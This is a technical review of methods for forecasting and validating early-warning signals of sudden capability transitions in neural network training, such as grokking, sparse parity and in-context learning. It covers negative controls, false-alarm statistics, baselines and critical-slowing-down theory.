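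Event times also vary among runs that succeed. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) trained three seeds at each of several settings, and the standard deviation of the waiting time was 22 to 71 percent of its mean. These estimates are rough with only three seeds, but the spread is clearly too large to ignore.

The same paper shows why a sweep should change one quantity at a time. In its runs with several seeds, the training set grew with the task parameter $K$, from 5,000 examples at $K=5$ to 36,000 at $K=36$. In a control with 10,000 examples throughout, the wait was about 1,600 steps at every value of $K$. The wait therefore depended on the size of the training set, although the runs with several seeds alone would have suggested that it depended on $K$.

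Extrapolating from one training-set size to another is also risky. Edelman and colleagues found that, with a fixed set of sparse parity examples, using a larger set could lower the chance of success and increase the training time needed to reach it.

### The weight norm can change the wait more than the task does

Changing the optimizer settings can greatly shift when a transition happens, even if the task stays the same. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by a prime number. They tracked the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which rises while the network memorizes its training examples and then falls under weight decay. For a given task size and weight decay, networks grokked when the norm had fallen to nearly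 the same value, within 1 to 2 percent across different amounts of training data.

To find out whether the norm causes the delay, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of that value. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but the time this took followed an exponential law:

$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto e^{\alpha\rho},\qquad\alpha\approx7.5.$$

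Raising the norm by 10 percent of its usual value thus roughly doubles the wait before grokking. The table gives the median grokking time, in steps, over 16 seeds for each setting.

| Norm, $\rho$ | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Over this range, varying the norm changed the wait by a factor of 19 at the lower learning rate, while an eightfold change in learning rate changed the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. The learning rate matters more when the norm is not held fixed. In ordinary training with stronger weight decay, a tenfold range of learning rates changed the grokking time sevenfold.

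Above about $\rho=1.25$, the wait grew more slowly than the exponential law predicts. In a small attention model the exponent was about 15, so the same 10 percent increase would multiply the wait by 4.5. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals and is standard in transformers, largely removed the effect. On sparse parity, networks again grokked at a consistent norm, but holding the norm higher did not reproduce the full delay law.

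An experimenter should therefore keep weight decay, learning rate and normalization the same in calibration and test runs, and repeat the calibration after changing any of them. A one-off change to the weight norm matters much less. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and continued training, the grokking time stayed within about 15 percent of normal.

### A run without an event may only be late

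The delay law shows how stopping training too early can create false negatives. At a learning rate of 0.001 and $\rho=1.30$, none of the 16 networks had grokked by step 20,000, but at least 12 had by step 30,000. Truong and colleagues first took the 20,000-step result as evidence that a high norm prevents grokking, but corrected this after extending the runs. In a repeat experiment with a budget of 160,000 steps, all 12 seeds grokked before step 47,000.

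A run that reaches the end of its budget without an event should be recorded as "no event by step $T$". It should count as a negative run only if there is a separate reason the capability could not appear. The budget for runs that should succeed can be several times the slowest calibration time.

The interval between evaluations also limits precision. If a network is evaluated every 500 steps, the capability may have appeared up to 500 steps before its recorded event time, so a warning with a lead time of 300 steps may have come after the capability appeared. Many experimenters run each evaluation at a constant multiple of the previous evaluation's step number, so that long runs need fewer evaluations. With a factor of 1.2, an event recorded at step 10,000 could have happened any time after step 8,333.

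The choice of measure can also change when the transition appears to happen. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tracked the attention heads that let a language model copy earlier text. The model's copying accuracy rose slightly later than the attention score of these heads. The same indicator would therefore appear to give more warning if tested against accuracy than against the attention score.

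### How each family supplies negative runs

**Regression with too few training tasks.** Networks trained with $M$ well below the threshold can serve as negatives, unless they show the temporary generalization that Wurgaft and colleagues describe. An alarm before that temporary success would be correct, so the experimenter should measure the error on new tasks throughout training, exclude any run that ever meets the success criterion, and choose $M$ small enough that few runs do.

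For the parity task, the random-label runs that Barak and colleagues used as a control can serve as negatives, but only if the labels are completely random. If 49 percent of the labels are flipped, their correlation with the true parity falls from 1 to 0.02. Detecting the signal then takes about 2,500 times as many examples, but a network can still learn the task, so the transition is delayed rather than prevented.

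Giving a model too little computation for the depth of a multi-step task can block the capability. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and has to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. A mask lets information travel only one link per repetition. With one repetition fewer than the path has links, accuracy falls to chance. This block is very dependable because the information cannot reach its destination. On nested logical expressions, accuracy declined gradually, so removing a repetition there would less reliably produce a run in which the capability never appears.

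Theorems offer another guarantee, but a narrow one. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) discusses a proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that a one-layer transformer below a certain size cannot solve three composition tasks, including composing two functions. The proof does not cover transformers with more layers. Removing layers also removes parameters, so the experimenter should widen the shallower network to compensate. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check, and their one-layer networks failed on the longer sums at every width they tried.

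Models can get around the block by learning a shortcut. In an early version of *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80 because they had learned to guess the answer from the last few relations in the question. Different chains merge when, for example, several people share a teacher, and the end of the question can then be enough to identify the answer. The experimenters rebuilt the data so that no relation mapped two entities to the same one. The answer then depends on the whole chain, so a network that skips steps cannot find it.

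Howe's runs on text without repetition are negatives because the model has no reason to learn copying. Natural text allows a milder version. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, copying heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 percent of text passages contained repeated word pairs. These runs are weaker evidence that the capability could not appear, because they stopped after a billion tokens and their text still contained some repetition.

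### Trap negatives

An indicator may give no warning for networks trained on random labels because nothing at all develops in them, so this result doesn't show that it can distinguish the approaching capability from other kinds of learning. A trap negative tests this by using training conditions that otherwise encourage the supposed precursor to develop while still blocking the capability.

Howe's trap concerns attention to the previous token, which normally develops before copying. He built a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Networks developed this attention whether or not they could learn to copy, so an alarm based on it alone went off in all ten runs where copying was blocked.

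Similar traps are possible in the other families. For parity, the generator could produce random labels that agree with one input bit 51 percent of the time. The weight on that bit would move steadily in one direction, much as a relevant weight does during the plateau, but the network could never exceed 51 percent accuracy. An indicator based on the largest weight movement would probably raise an alarm. For stored facts, an experimenter could train on single-hop questions alone. The network would learn to look up each fact, and a probe could detect those lookups even though the network was never trained to combine them.

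### Indicators that read the parameter setting

Suppose half the runs have three relevant bits and the other half have four, and every four-bit run takes longer than every three-bit run. An indicator that is higher in the four-bit runs but otherwise random will have a rank correlation of about 0.75 with event time. Within each half the correlation is zero, because the indicator reflects only the setting and contains no information about the progress of any individual run.

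The same problem arises when positive and negative runs have different settings. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tests an indicator on modular addition using runs with five weight-decay settings. Weight decay affects whether a network groks within the training budget, but it also affects many other things an indicator could detect, including the weight norm. The paper reports that the norm itself separates positive from negative runs well. It therefore adds a comparison among runs with the same weight decay, which is much better evidence that the indicator measures something other than the difference in weight decay.

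*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) reports on networks that learn without labels and can get worse during training. After a change in how the alarm threshold was set, one indicator gave more timely alarms, but only in networks with a wider projector, one of their components. It also raised an alarm in most wide-projector runs that did not decline. The alarms therefore appear to have depended more on the architecture than on the decline.

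To exclude this fault, each setting needs both positive and negative runs, and the experimenter should score the indicator separately within each setting. Matching runs in pairs makes the comparison stricter. In parity, two networks can start with the same weights and see the same inputs in the same order, one with parity labels and the other with random ones. Truong and colleagues similarly matched each held-norm run with an unconstrained run that shared its starting weights, data and early training.

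Testing the indicator at a setting not used to choose the alarm threshold is a further check. If it has only learned which values go with which setting, it should fail there.

### Indicators that do no better than a formula

An indicator can follow the transition and still tell the experimenter nothing new. Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict when copying heads would form from two quantities known before training:

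$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps, $B$ the number of sequences per batch and $C$ their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size shortens the wait by 23 percent, and doubling the length shortens it by 35 percent.

The predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the number of tokens per step ranged from 500 to 2 million, so even a rough formula would put the runs in nearly the right order. Testing an indicator over the same range would inflate its correlation too, so a value of 0.98 would not show that the indicator improves on the formula.

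The formula predicts the same event time for every seed at a given setting, so an indicator adds information if it predicts in which of these runs the event will come early and in which it will come late. When settings vary, the experimenter can divide each event time by the formula's prediction and test whether the indicator predicts the ratio. For parity, the formula's prediction would come from a curve in $n$ and $k$ fitted to the calibration runs. For temporary generalization in regression, it would come from the crossover time that Wurgaft and colleagues calculate from $M$. For multi-step tasks, it would come from a sweep over depth.

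An indicator with this fault can still have positive lead times. In Howe's 30 runs that differed only in seed, a clock that raises an alarm at step 5,000 would have preceded every event by 650 to 2,400 steps. It would also raise an alarm in every negative run that reached step 5,000, and it could not rank the positive runs. A clock set from the calibration runs is therefore a useful baseline for both false alarms and ranking.

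### How many negative runs are enough

Suppose an indicator raises false alarms in a fraction $q$ of negative runs. The probability that it raises none in $m$ independent runs is $(1-q)^m$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit on $q$ at 95 percent confidence:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/m}.$$

| Negative runs without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
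| 20 | 14% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

A single false alarm in 60 runs raises the limit from 4.9 to 7.7 percent, and it would then take 93 runs in total to bring the limit down to 5 percent.

The number $m$ is a count of runs, because measurements from the same run are not independent. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested its monitor on 12 held-out runs that never became harmful and found no false alarms. That gives an upper limit of 22 percent on the false-alarm rate per run. Each run had 13 checkpoints, and treating all 156 as independent would give a misleadingly low limit of 1.9 percent.

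The limit also applies only to the mix of negatives in the test. Howe had 33 blocked runs, which give a limit of 8.7 percent if none triggers an alarm. Only ten of them were traps, so the limit for traps alone is 26 percent. Adding runs in which nothing develops would lower the overall limit without making the indicator less likely to raise a false alarm on a trap.

### A complete design on parity

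Barak and colleagues trained large numbers of networks on parities with three relevant bits and input lengths of 30, 40 and 50, using batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. These settings are a good starting point. A width of 100 hidden neurons is reasonable, because much wider networks have fewer slow runs, which leaves less variation for an indicator to predict.

| Runs | Labels | Input lengths | Number |
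|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Parity | 30, 40, 50 | 60 |
| Calibration | Random | 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| Test | Parity | 30, 40, 50 | 60 |
| Test | Random | 30, 40, 50 | 60 |
| Test | Trap | 30, 40, 50 | 60 |
| Test | Parity | 45 | 20 |

The experiment has 290 runs in total, with each row's runs split equally among its lengths. This is small for such a task. For comparison, Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks on sparse parity.

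A run succeeds when it first reaches 99 percent accuracy on 8,192 new examples and stays there at the next evaluation. The experimenter evaluates each run at intervals of about 2 percent of the median event time, which a few pilot runs can estimate. The 60 calibration runs with parity labels give a range of event times for each length, and a curve fitted to their medians predicts the event time for length 45. The experimenter uses all 90 calibration runs to set the indicator's alarm threshold and fixes it before training any test run. The threshold does not depend on the trap runs, so they test the indicator on something new.

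In the test, each parity run at lengths 30, 40 and 50 has a random-label partner and a trap partner with the same starting weights and inputs. The experimenter monitors both partners until the step when the parity run succeeds. Each negative run therefore lasts as long as a real plateau, so an indicator can't score well just because the negative runs were too short to trigger it. If a parity run has not succeeded after five times the slowest calibration time, the experimenter reports it separately as late and monitors its partners up to the same step.

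The scoring has four parts:

- **False alarms.** No alarm in 60 random-label runs puts the upper limit at 4.9 percent, and the same holds for the 60 traps. The experimenter should not pool them into 120, because partners share starting weights.
- **Lead time.** The indicator's median lead should be long enough to be useful and well above the interval between evaluations.
- **Ranking within each length.** With 20 runs, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.
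- **Error compared with the baselines.** The indicator's forecast should be closer to the event time than the calibration median at lengths 30, 40 and 50, and closer than the fitted curve at length 45.

Parity needs one more baseline because its event times depend heavily on the starting weights and may therefore be partly predictable before training begins. The experimenter should also apply the indicator at step 0, if it can be computed there. If the forecast is just as accurate at step 0 as during the plateau, its accuracy comes from the starting weights, and measuring the indicator during the plateau adds nothing.

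## Which transitions should be preceded by slowing down

The warning signals ecologists use, rising variance and rising autocorrelation, come from the theory of critical slowing down. Most transitions in parity, regression and multi-step tasks do not meet the theory's assumptions, so flat variance before one of them is not evidence against the theory.

### Recovery weakens before a stable state disappears

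The theory describes a system that stays near a stable state while small random disturbances push it about. As an outside condition, such as the number of predators in a lake, slowly changes, the system takes longer and longer to return to that state after each disturbance. At a critical value of the condition, the stable state vanishes and the system moves to another one.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) sets out two assumptions about speed: the disturbances must vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the outside condition drifts. Otherwise the system never settles, and its fluctuations do not reflect its stability.

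A one-line model shows why variance rises. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the resting state at step $t$, and let $a$, between 0 and 1, be the share of that distance that remains one step later:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with variance $s^2$. Once the system has settled, the variance $v$ is the same at every step, so $v=a^2v+s^2$ and

$$v=\frac{s^2}{1-a^2}.$$

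The correlation between successive values, the autocorrelation, is $a$ itself. As recovery weakens, $a$ approaches 1 and both quantities rise.

| $a$ | Variance | Steps to lose 90% of a disturbance | Independent measurements equivalent to 1,000 successive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.33\,s^2$ | 3.3 | 600 |
| 0.9 | $5.26\,s^2$ | 22 | 105 |
| 0.99 | $50.3\,s^2$ | 229 | 10 |

The last column, $1{,}000\,(1-a^2)/(1+a^2)$, applies to variance estimates when the noise is normally distributed. The variance is high near the transition, but successive measurements are so similar that an observer needs a long record to estimate it.

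How fast the variance grows also depends on the kind of transition. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish. Before this transition, the variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance to the critical value. Before several other common bifurcations, it is inversely proportional to the distance itself. Cutting the distance to a quarter therefore doubles the variance before a saddle-node bifurcation and quadruples it before the others.

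Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses this accelerating growth as a warning sign. His method fits a straight line and a power law to the variances measured so far, and triggers an alarm when the power law fits clearly better three times in a row. In simulations of a system with two stable states, the alarm came before the transition in all 100 runs. The method's estimates of the critical value were only moderately accurate, and those made at the earliest alarms were well before the true value.

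### When the signals stay flat or mislead

Even before a genuine saddle-node bifurcation, an observer can miss the signal by measuring the wrong quantity. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a measurement that mixes the weakening direction with another direction whose stability never changes. At a distance $d$ from the critical value, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{4\sqrt d}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2\beta},$$

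where $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the noise contributed by the weakening and the stable direction, and $\beta$ is the constant recovery rate of the stable one. Only the first term grows as $d$ shrinks. Suppose $\beta=1$, $d$ starts at 0.5, and an alarm triggers when the variance has risen by 50 percent. If the observer measures the weakening direction alone, 44 percent of the distance remains at the alarm. With equal noise from both directions, 21 percent remains, and with $\sigma_Y$ ten times $\sigma_X$, only 0.02 percent. The loss of a neural network combines the effects of all its weights, so it could easily hide a weakening direction in this way.

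Inertia can also hide the signal. In a strongly damped system, the autocorrelation of the position starts close to 1, so it can rise only slightly, and the variance of the speed stays constant until the transition. Gradient descent with momentum also has inertia, so the size of the weight updates may be a poor indicator. Slowly varying noise is less of a problem. According to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, it makes the variance rise faster, but observers need longer records to detect the rise.

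Warning indicators can also give false alarms. Masuda gives the example of pure noise whose amplitude gradually increases. Its variance rises steadily although no transition is coming. During training, the random part of the gradient changes with the learning rate, the batch size and the errors the network still makes, so the variance of the weights can rise for reasons unrelated to stability.

A large disturbance can also push a system out of a state that is still stable. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that grokking happens this way. In its simplified model, weight decay creates a low-accuracy state with a barrier around it, and random variation between batches eventually carries the network over the barrier. The escape time $\tau$ follows

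$$\ln\tau\propto\frac{B}{\eta},$$

with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$. If the barrier multiplies the wait by 100, doubling the batch size raises that factor to 10,000. The barrier stays the same throughout the wait, so the fluctuations before the escape should look the same early and late.

### A parity plateau has no stable state to lose

The task settings stay fixed during a parity plateau, so no outside condition drifts, and the network is not resting in a stable state either. Under the growth equation for the relevant weights, $dw/dt=w^{k-1}$, a small disturbance $\delta$ to the weight changes at the rate

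$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=(k-1)\,w^{k-2}\,\delta.$$

When the weight $w$ is positive and $k\geq3$, the disturbance grows instead of fading. With $k=3$, it grows at a rate of 0.02 when $w=0.01$ and 0.2 when $w=0.1$. The dynamics are slowest at the start of the plateau and speed up towards the transition, which is the opposite of critical slowing down. In the one-line model, $a$ starts just above 1, so the variance does not settle to a fixed value.

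The autocorrelation of the weights is therefore close to 1 from the beginning, so a rise in it cannot serve as a warning. Accuracy gives no warning either, because its variance and autocorrelation stay flat until the network does better than chance. While the network is guessing, each score on 8,192 new examples has a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points and is independent of the last. The spread of the weights across seeds grows during the plateau, but it also grows when the labels are random.

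Calling a change a "phase transition" gives no reason to expect slowing before it. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) uses the term for sudden changes in sparse parity and modular arithmetic, and defines it as a bend in the loss curve after which performance does not return to chance. That definition does not involve a stable state or a drifting condition. "Critical" also has other meanings. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) applies it to networks whose signals neither die out nor explode as they pass through the layers, and *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) applies it to a change in the geometry of the gradients.

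### Drifting quantities inside the network

A quantity inside the network can serve as the outside condition if it changes much more slowly than everything else. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives a possible example, in which a control quantity rises during training and reaches its moving critical value around step 300. The new structure starts to form shortly afterwards. This leaves little time to measure slowing, because a single disturbance takes 229 steps to fade at $a=0.99$.

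In grokking, the weight norm is the obvious candidate. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes weight decay as a sustained pressure towards smaller weights, though its geometric signals could not be used to predict which tasks would grok. But the networks of Truong and colleagues grokked at whatever norm the experimenters imposed, so the memorizing state does not seem to vanish at any particular value. The wait before grokking grew exponentially with the norm, which looks more like escape over a barrier. However, the time noise takes to drive a network over a high barrier should depend strongly on the learning rate, and the wait depended on it only weakly, so the mechanism remains unresolved.

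In Zhao's picture of grokking, a memorizing state and a structured state coexist, and training gradually changes which one dominates. The dominant state can change while both are still stable, and in that case slowing down need not precede the transition.

### In-context regression slows down across runs

$M$ stays fixed during a regression run, so slowing could appear only when runs are compared, with those near the task-diversity threshold taking longer to converge. The later loss of ridge-like behaviour happens within a run, but in the account by Wurgaft and colleagues, the network shifts smoothly from one predictor to the other and no stable state vanishes.

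Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve a case of slower convergence exactly. Their network is a single linear attention layer. Each of the $P$ training sequences has its own task, so $P$ counts both sequences and tasks. When one block of weights is zero, the prediction for sequence $\mu$ is a weighted sum of $D^2$ numbers $\mathbf{s}_\mu$ computed from that sequence, with one trained weight for each. The loss then has the same curvature everywhere, given by the matrix

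$$H=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\mathbf{s}_\mu\mathbf{s}_\mu^\top.$$

Training moves the weights independently along each eigenvector of $H$. The distance from the final value along each eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\Lambda t}$, where $\Lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue determines how long the network takes to settle.

For large $D$, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of matrices built from random data. With $\alpha=P/D^2$, the lower edge of the non-zero eigenvalues is $(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2/\alpha$ in units of $\kappa_D/D^3$. Here $\kappa_D=1+(D+1)/N$, and $N$ is the number of examples in a sequence. Substituting $\alpha$ gives

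$$\Lambda_{\min}=\frac{\kappa_D}{D^3}\left(1-\frac{D}{\sqrt P}\right)^2.$$

At $P=4D^2$, the squared bracket is 0.25. At $P=1.21D^2$, it is about 0.008, so the slowest direction takes 30 times as long to settle. Close to $P=D^2$, the settling time grows as the inverse square of the relative distance. Below $D^2$, $D^2-P$ eigenvalues are exactly zero. The data produce no gradient in those directions, so the weights never settle there.

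The formula gives zero at $P=D^2$, but a finite network has a small positive value. For a square matrix of random data, the smallest eigenvalue is on the order of $1/D^4$ in the same units. With $D=10$ and $N=100$, this comes to about $10^{-7}$, which agrees with the value Bai and Huang report.

If random noise of equal strength $T$ in every direction acts on the weights during training, their variance along an eigenvector is $T/\Lambda$, the continuous-time version of $s^2/(1-a^2)$. The variance therefore increases in proportion to the settling time, and in the slowest direction it is also 30 times as high at $1.21D^2$ as at $4D^2$. But noise from random batches tends to be weaker in flat directions, because it is the prediction error multiplied by the same data that determine the curvature. If the variance of this noise were exactly proportional to $\Lambda$, the two effects would cancel,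 and the variance of the weights would stay constant while recovery slowed.

The slowing peaks at $P=D^2$, where there are as many sequences as weights, rather than where the new ability appears. Lu and colleagues found their double-descent peak at the same point and their task-diversity transition at $M=D$. In the small networks that Bai and Huang simulated, the change from memorizing to generalizing came at a $P$ above $D^2$.

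Weight decay can remove the slowing almost entirely, because it adds the same constant to every rate. With $D=10$, $N=100$ and a weight decay of 0.01, the slowest rate is 0.01028 at $P=4D^2$ and 0.01001 at $P=1.21D^2$, a difference of less than 3 percent. Networks with this weight decay still memorized at small $P$ and generalized at large $P$, so the ability can change without a noticeable slowdown.

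A linear model leaves out much of what happens in a transformer. It has no competing stable states, and its curvature is constant throughout a run, so its recovery rates stay fixed during training, whereas a full transformer's can change. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above their threshold had learning curves much like those of a network with unlimited tasks, but slow recovery in a few directions could easily go unnoticed in such curves. If convergence does take longer near $M^*$, networks trained for a fixed number of steps will be furthest from converged at the settings that locate the threshold.

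### Multi-step tasks differ among themselves

In the model that Okawa and colleagues use for unseen combinations, the waiting time for the last part is memoryless, so nothing slows down beforehand. In the random hierarchy model, the number of training examples is fixed for each run, so any slowing would again appear across runs with different numbers of examples.

The percolation task comes closest to the theory, because its graph approaches the threshold gradually as the training data link more nouns and properties. Below the threshold, let $g$ be the factor by which two steps through the graph multiply the number of nouns reached. Starting from one noun, the expected total is

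$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g},$$

which is 2 for $g=0.5$, 10 for $g=0.9$ and 100 for $g=0.99$. One new fact could therefore affect more and more nouns as the threshold approaches. An experimenter could test whether a network behaves this way by training it briefly on a single new pair and counting how many other predictions change.

### What experiments have measured

Very few experiments have measured variance, autocorrelation or recovery in a network before a transition. The most direct one, in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026), compares settled networks at different distances from a critical point. It studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer only under particular training conditions. A penalty in the loss discourages the network from using features whose behaviour varies between training environments. If the penalty is quadratic in the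 weights, the network stops using the shortcut entirely at a finite penalty strength, whereas if it is quartic, the network uses the shortcut less as the penalty increases but never stops using it entirely.

Their smooth network had eight inputs and one hidden neuron, and they trained it with five seeds on four environments of 1,024 examples each. At every penalty strength, they found the weights at which training settles, moved them slightly in both directions along the slowest eigenvector, and measured how long they took to return. Recovery time grew in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical strength under the quadratic penalty, but stayed finite under the quartic penalty. Slow recovery thus distinguished a sharp loss from a gradual one. The staircase control is meant to make a similar distinction for parity.

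The number of steps for a disturbance to fall to a tenth of its size is $\ln(0.1)/\ln(1-\eta\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature. Wang and colleagues found that measured recovery closely matched this formula at a learning rate of 0.03. For the parameters of their simplest model, it gives about 5,600 steps at 10 percent above the critical strength and 53,000 at 1 percent. The choice of measurement matters here too, because the weights respond more and more strongly to a small push near the critical point, but the response of the shortcut's contribution to the prediction can stay finite because that contribution is proportional to the square of the weight.

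No network in this experiment approached the critical point during a run, and other measurements of slowing also compare separate runs. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) trained networks of different widths to a target loss. The inverse of the training time fell almost linearly as width decreased, and extrapolated to zero at a critical width.

Training can also slow down because the data come from a physical system at its own critical point. In *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026), training time grows as the square of the system's length under gradient descent, and in proportion to the length with well-tuned momentum. *Performance of machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo in sampling from simple statistical physics models* (2025) reports that training on a system of $N$ parts takes $\sqrt N$ times as long at the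 critical temperature, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 parts. This kind of slowdown gives no advance warning of a new ability.

Slowing occurs within a training run in energy-based models, which learn a probability distribution and produce samples by repeated random updates. The weights are fixed during these updates and change gradually over training, so they act as the slowly changing condition. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) reports a series of transitions during training. As each one approaches, the susceptibility (how strongly the samples respond to a small push) grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance to the transition, and sampling takes longer to settle. An observer would have to look for this slowing in the samples rather than in the loss or the weights.

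Language models can show a similar slowing in their output, but not before the transition. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. At intermediate temperatures, the frequency of proper nouns took longer to settle. This slowing and the transition between low and high temperatures both appeared around training step 100.

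Experiments that disturb a network during training could measure recovery directly. *Feature Lottery?* removed one of the constraints that stabilise its network and later restored it. When that constraint was centring or a running average, the network did not recover within eight epochs. Networks recovered better from milder disruptions. The paper did not measure how the recovery rate changed before a transition.

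The shortcut model could provide the missing test if an experimenter lowered the quadratic penalty slowly during one run. Above the critical strength, the network rests in a stable state without the feature. Below it, that state becomes unstable and the network acquires the feature. With a learning rate of 0.03 and the parameters of the simplest model, a disturbance takes about $230/\delta$ steps to shrink by a factor of $e$, where $\delta$ is the relative distance from the critical strength. If the penalty falls by an amount equal to the critical strength over $T$ steps, $\delta T$ steps remain before the crossing. The network can no longer keep up once

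$$\delta<\sqrt{\frac{230}{T}}.$$

That is the last 15 percent of the approach for $T=10{,}000$ and the last 1.5 percent for $T=1{,}000{,}000$. The experimenter would therefore need a long run and would have to measure the event time from the weights, because they start near zero and grow visibly only some time after the crossing.

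## What warning indicators have scored on transitions of known timing

No published study appears to have scored an alarm on sparse parity or in-context regression by measuring both lead times on runs that succeed and false alarms on runs that cannot succeed. Among multi-step tasks, the closest is SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, but the experimenter varied the learning rate rather than the number of steps. Most other scores come from tasks related to these three families, mainly grokking on modular arithmetic and induction in small language models.

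### Measurements on parity that stop short of an alarm

Several experiments, including that of Barak and colleagues, have found that networks learning parity change internally before their accuracy rises. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) compares networks that received 1,216 additional distinct examples with networks that received duplicates. On average over 25 starting models, three internal quantities differed between the groups by update 5, while accuracy did not differ until update 400. The early internal difference cannot serve as an alarm for a single run, because it is an average over many pairs of runs.

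Other measures give very little warning. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tests three on a related task, deciding whether two integers are both even or both odd. A loss computed from selected parts of the network began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The distance the weights had moved levelled off early in training, and the third measure changed at about the same time as the test loss. The experimenters analysed only runs with clear grokking, so they could not count false alarms on runs without it.

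Indicators based on the weight norm may not work on parity. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 15 runs with three relevant bits and input lengths of 20, 30 and 40. The networks learned the general rule at the same time as the training examples, or slightly earlier, so there was no grokking delay. Their weight norm ended higher than it was at memorization, whereas in modular addition it ends lower. An alarm triggered by a falling norm would probably have missed all 15 successes.

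### Oscillations in the loss

One early indicator needs only the learning curve. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that certain oscillations in the first few epochs predict whether a network will grok much later. They detect these oscillations with a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies.

The method takes little compute and predicts early whether grokking will happen, but it does not predict when. An experimenter can therefore count its hits and false alarms but has no forecast time to check. Howe later used the oscillations as a baseline for forecasts of timing.

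### The commutator defect

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Yongzhong Xu tests an indicator called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. From the current weights, the experimenter takes a step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, returns to the start, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two end points, $g_A$ and $g_B$ the gradients at the start and $\eta$ the step size, the defect is

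$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta\,g_A\rVert\cdot\lVert\eta\,g_B\rVert}.$$

The defect is zero when the loss surface has no curvature, because taking the two steps in either order leads to the same point. Curvature means that the first step changes the gradient for the second. Xu takes the median of five defect measurements and raises an alarm when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

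The defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. For small steps, the difference between the end points is approximately

$$\eta^2\left(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B\right),$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the curvature matrices for the two batches. Halving both gradients halves this difference but divides the denominator of $\mathcal D$ by four, so the defect doubles even though the curvature has not changed. Gradients usually shrink as a network memorizes its training data. Some of the rise before grokking may therefore come from memorization, which also happens in networks that never grok.

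On SCAN, Xu trained 13 networks at five learning rates, and 12 grokked. The alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of these and never went off in the twelfth. On a second task, which required tracking how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested, 15 of 16 networks grokked after training on only 50 sequences. The results table shows that the alarm came before grokking in all 15, although the text gives the number as 14.

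The false-alarm rate is unknown. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked, and some may still have triggered the alarm. In similar controls on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold without grokking, more than the tenfold rise the alarm rule requires.

Xu also tested whether the defect has a causal role. On SCAN, adding noise that increased the defect brought grokking forward to about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs. Penalizing the part of the gradient associated with the defect prevented grokking within the training budget. On modular arithmetic, suppressing the defect also prevented grokking, but increasing it had no effect. The process behind the defect therefore seems necessary for grokking, but it could also occur in many runs that never grok.

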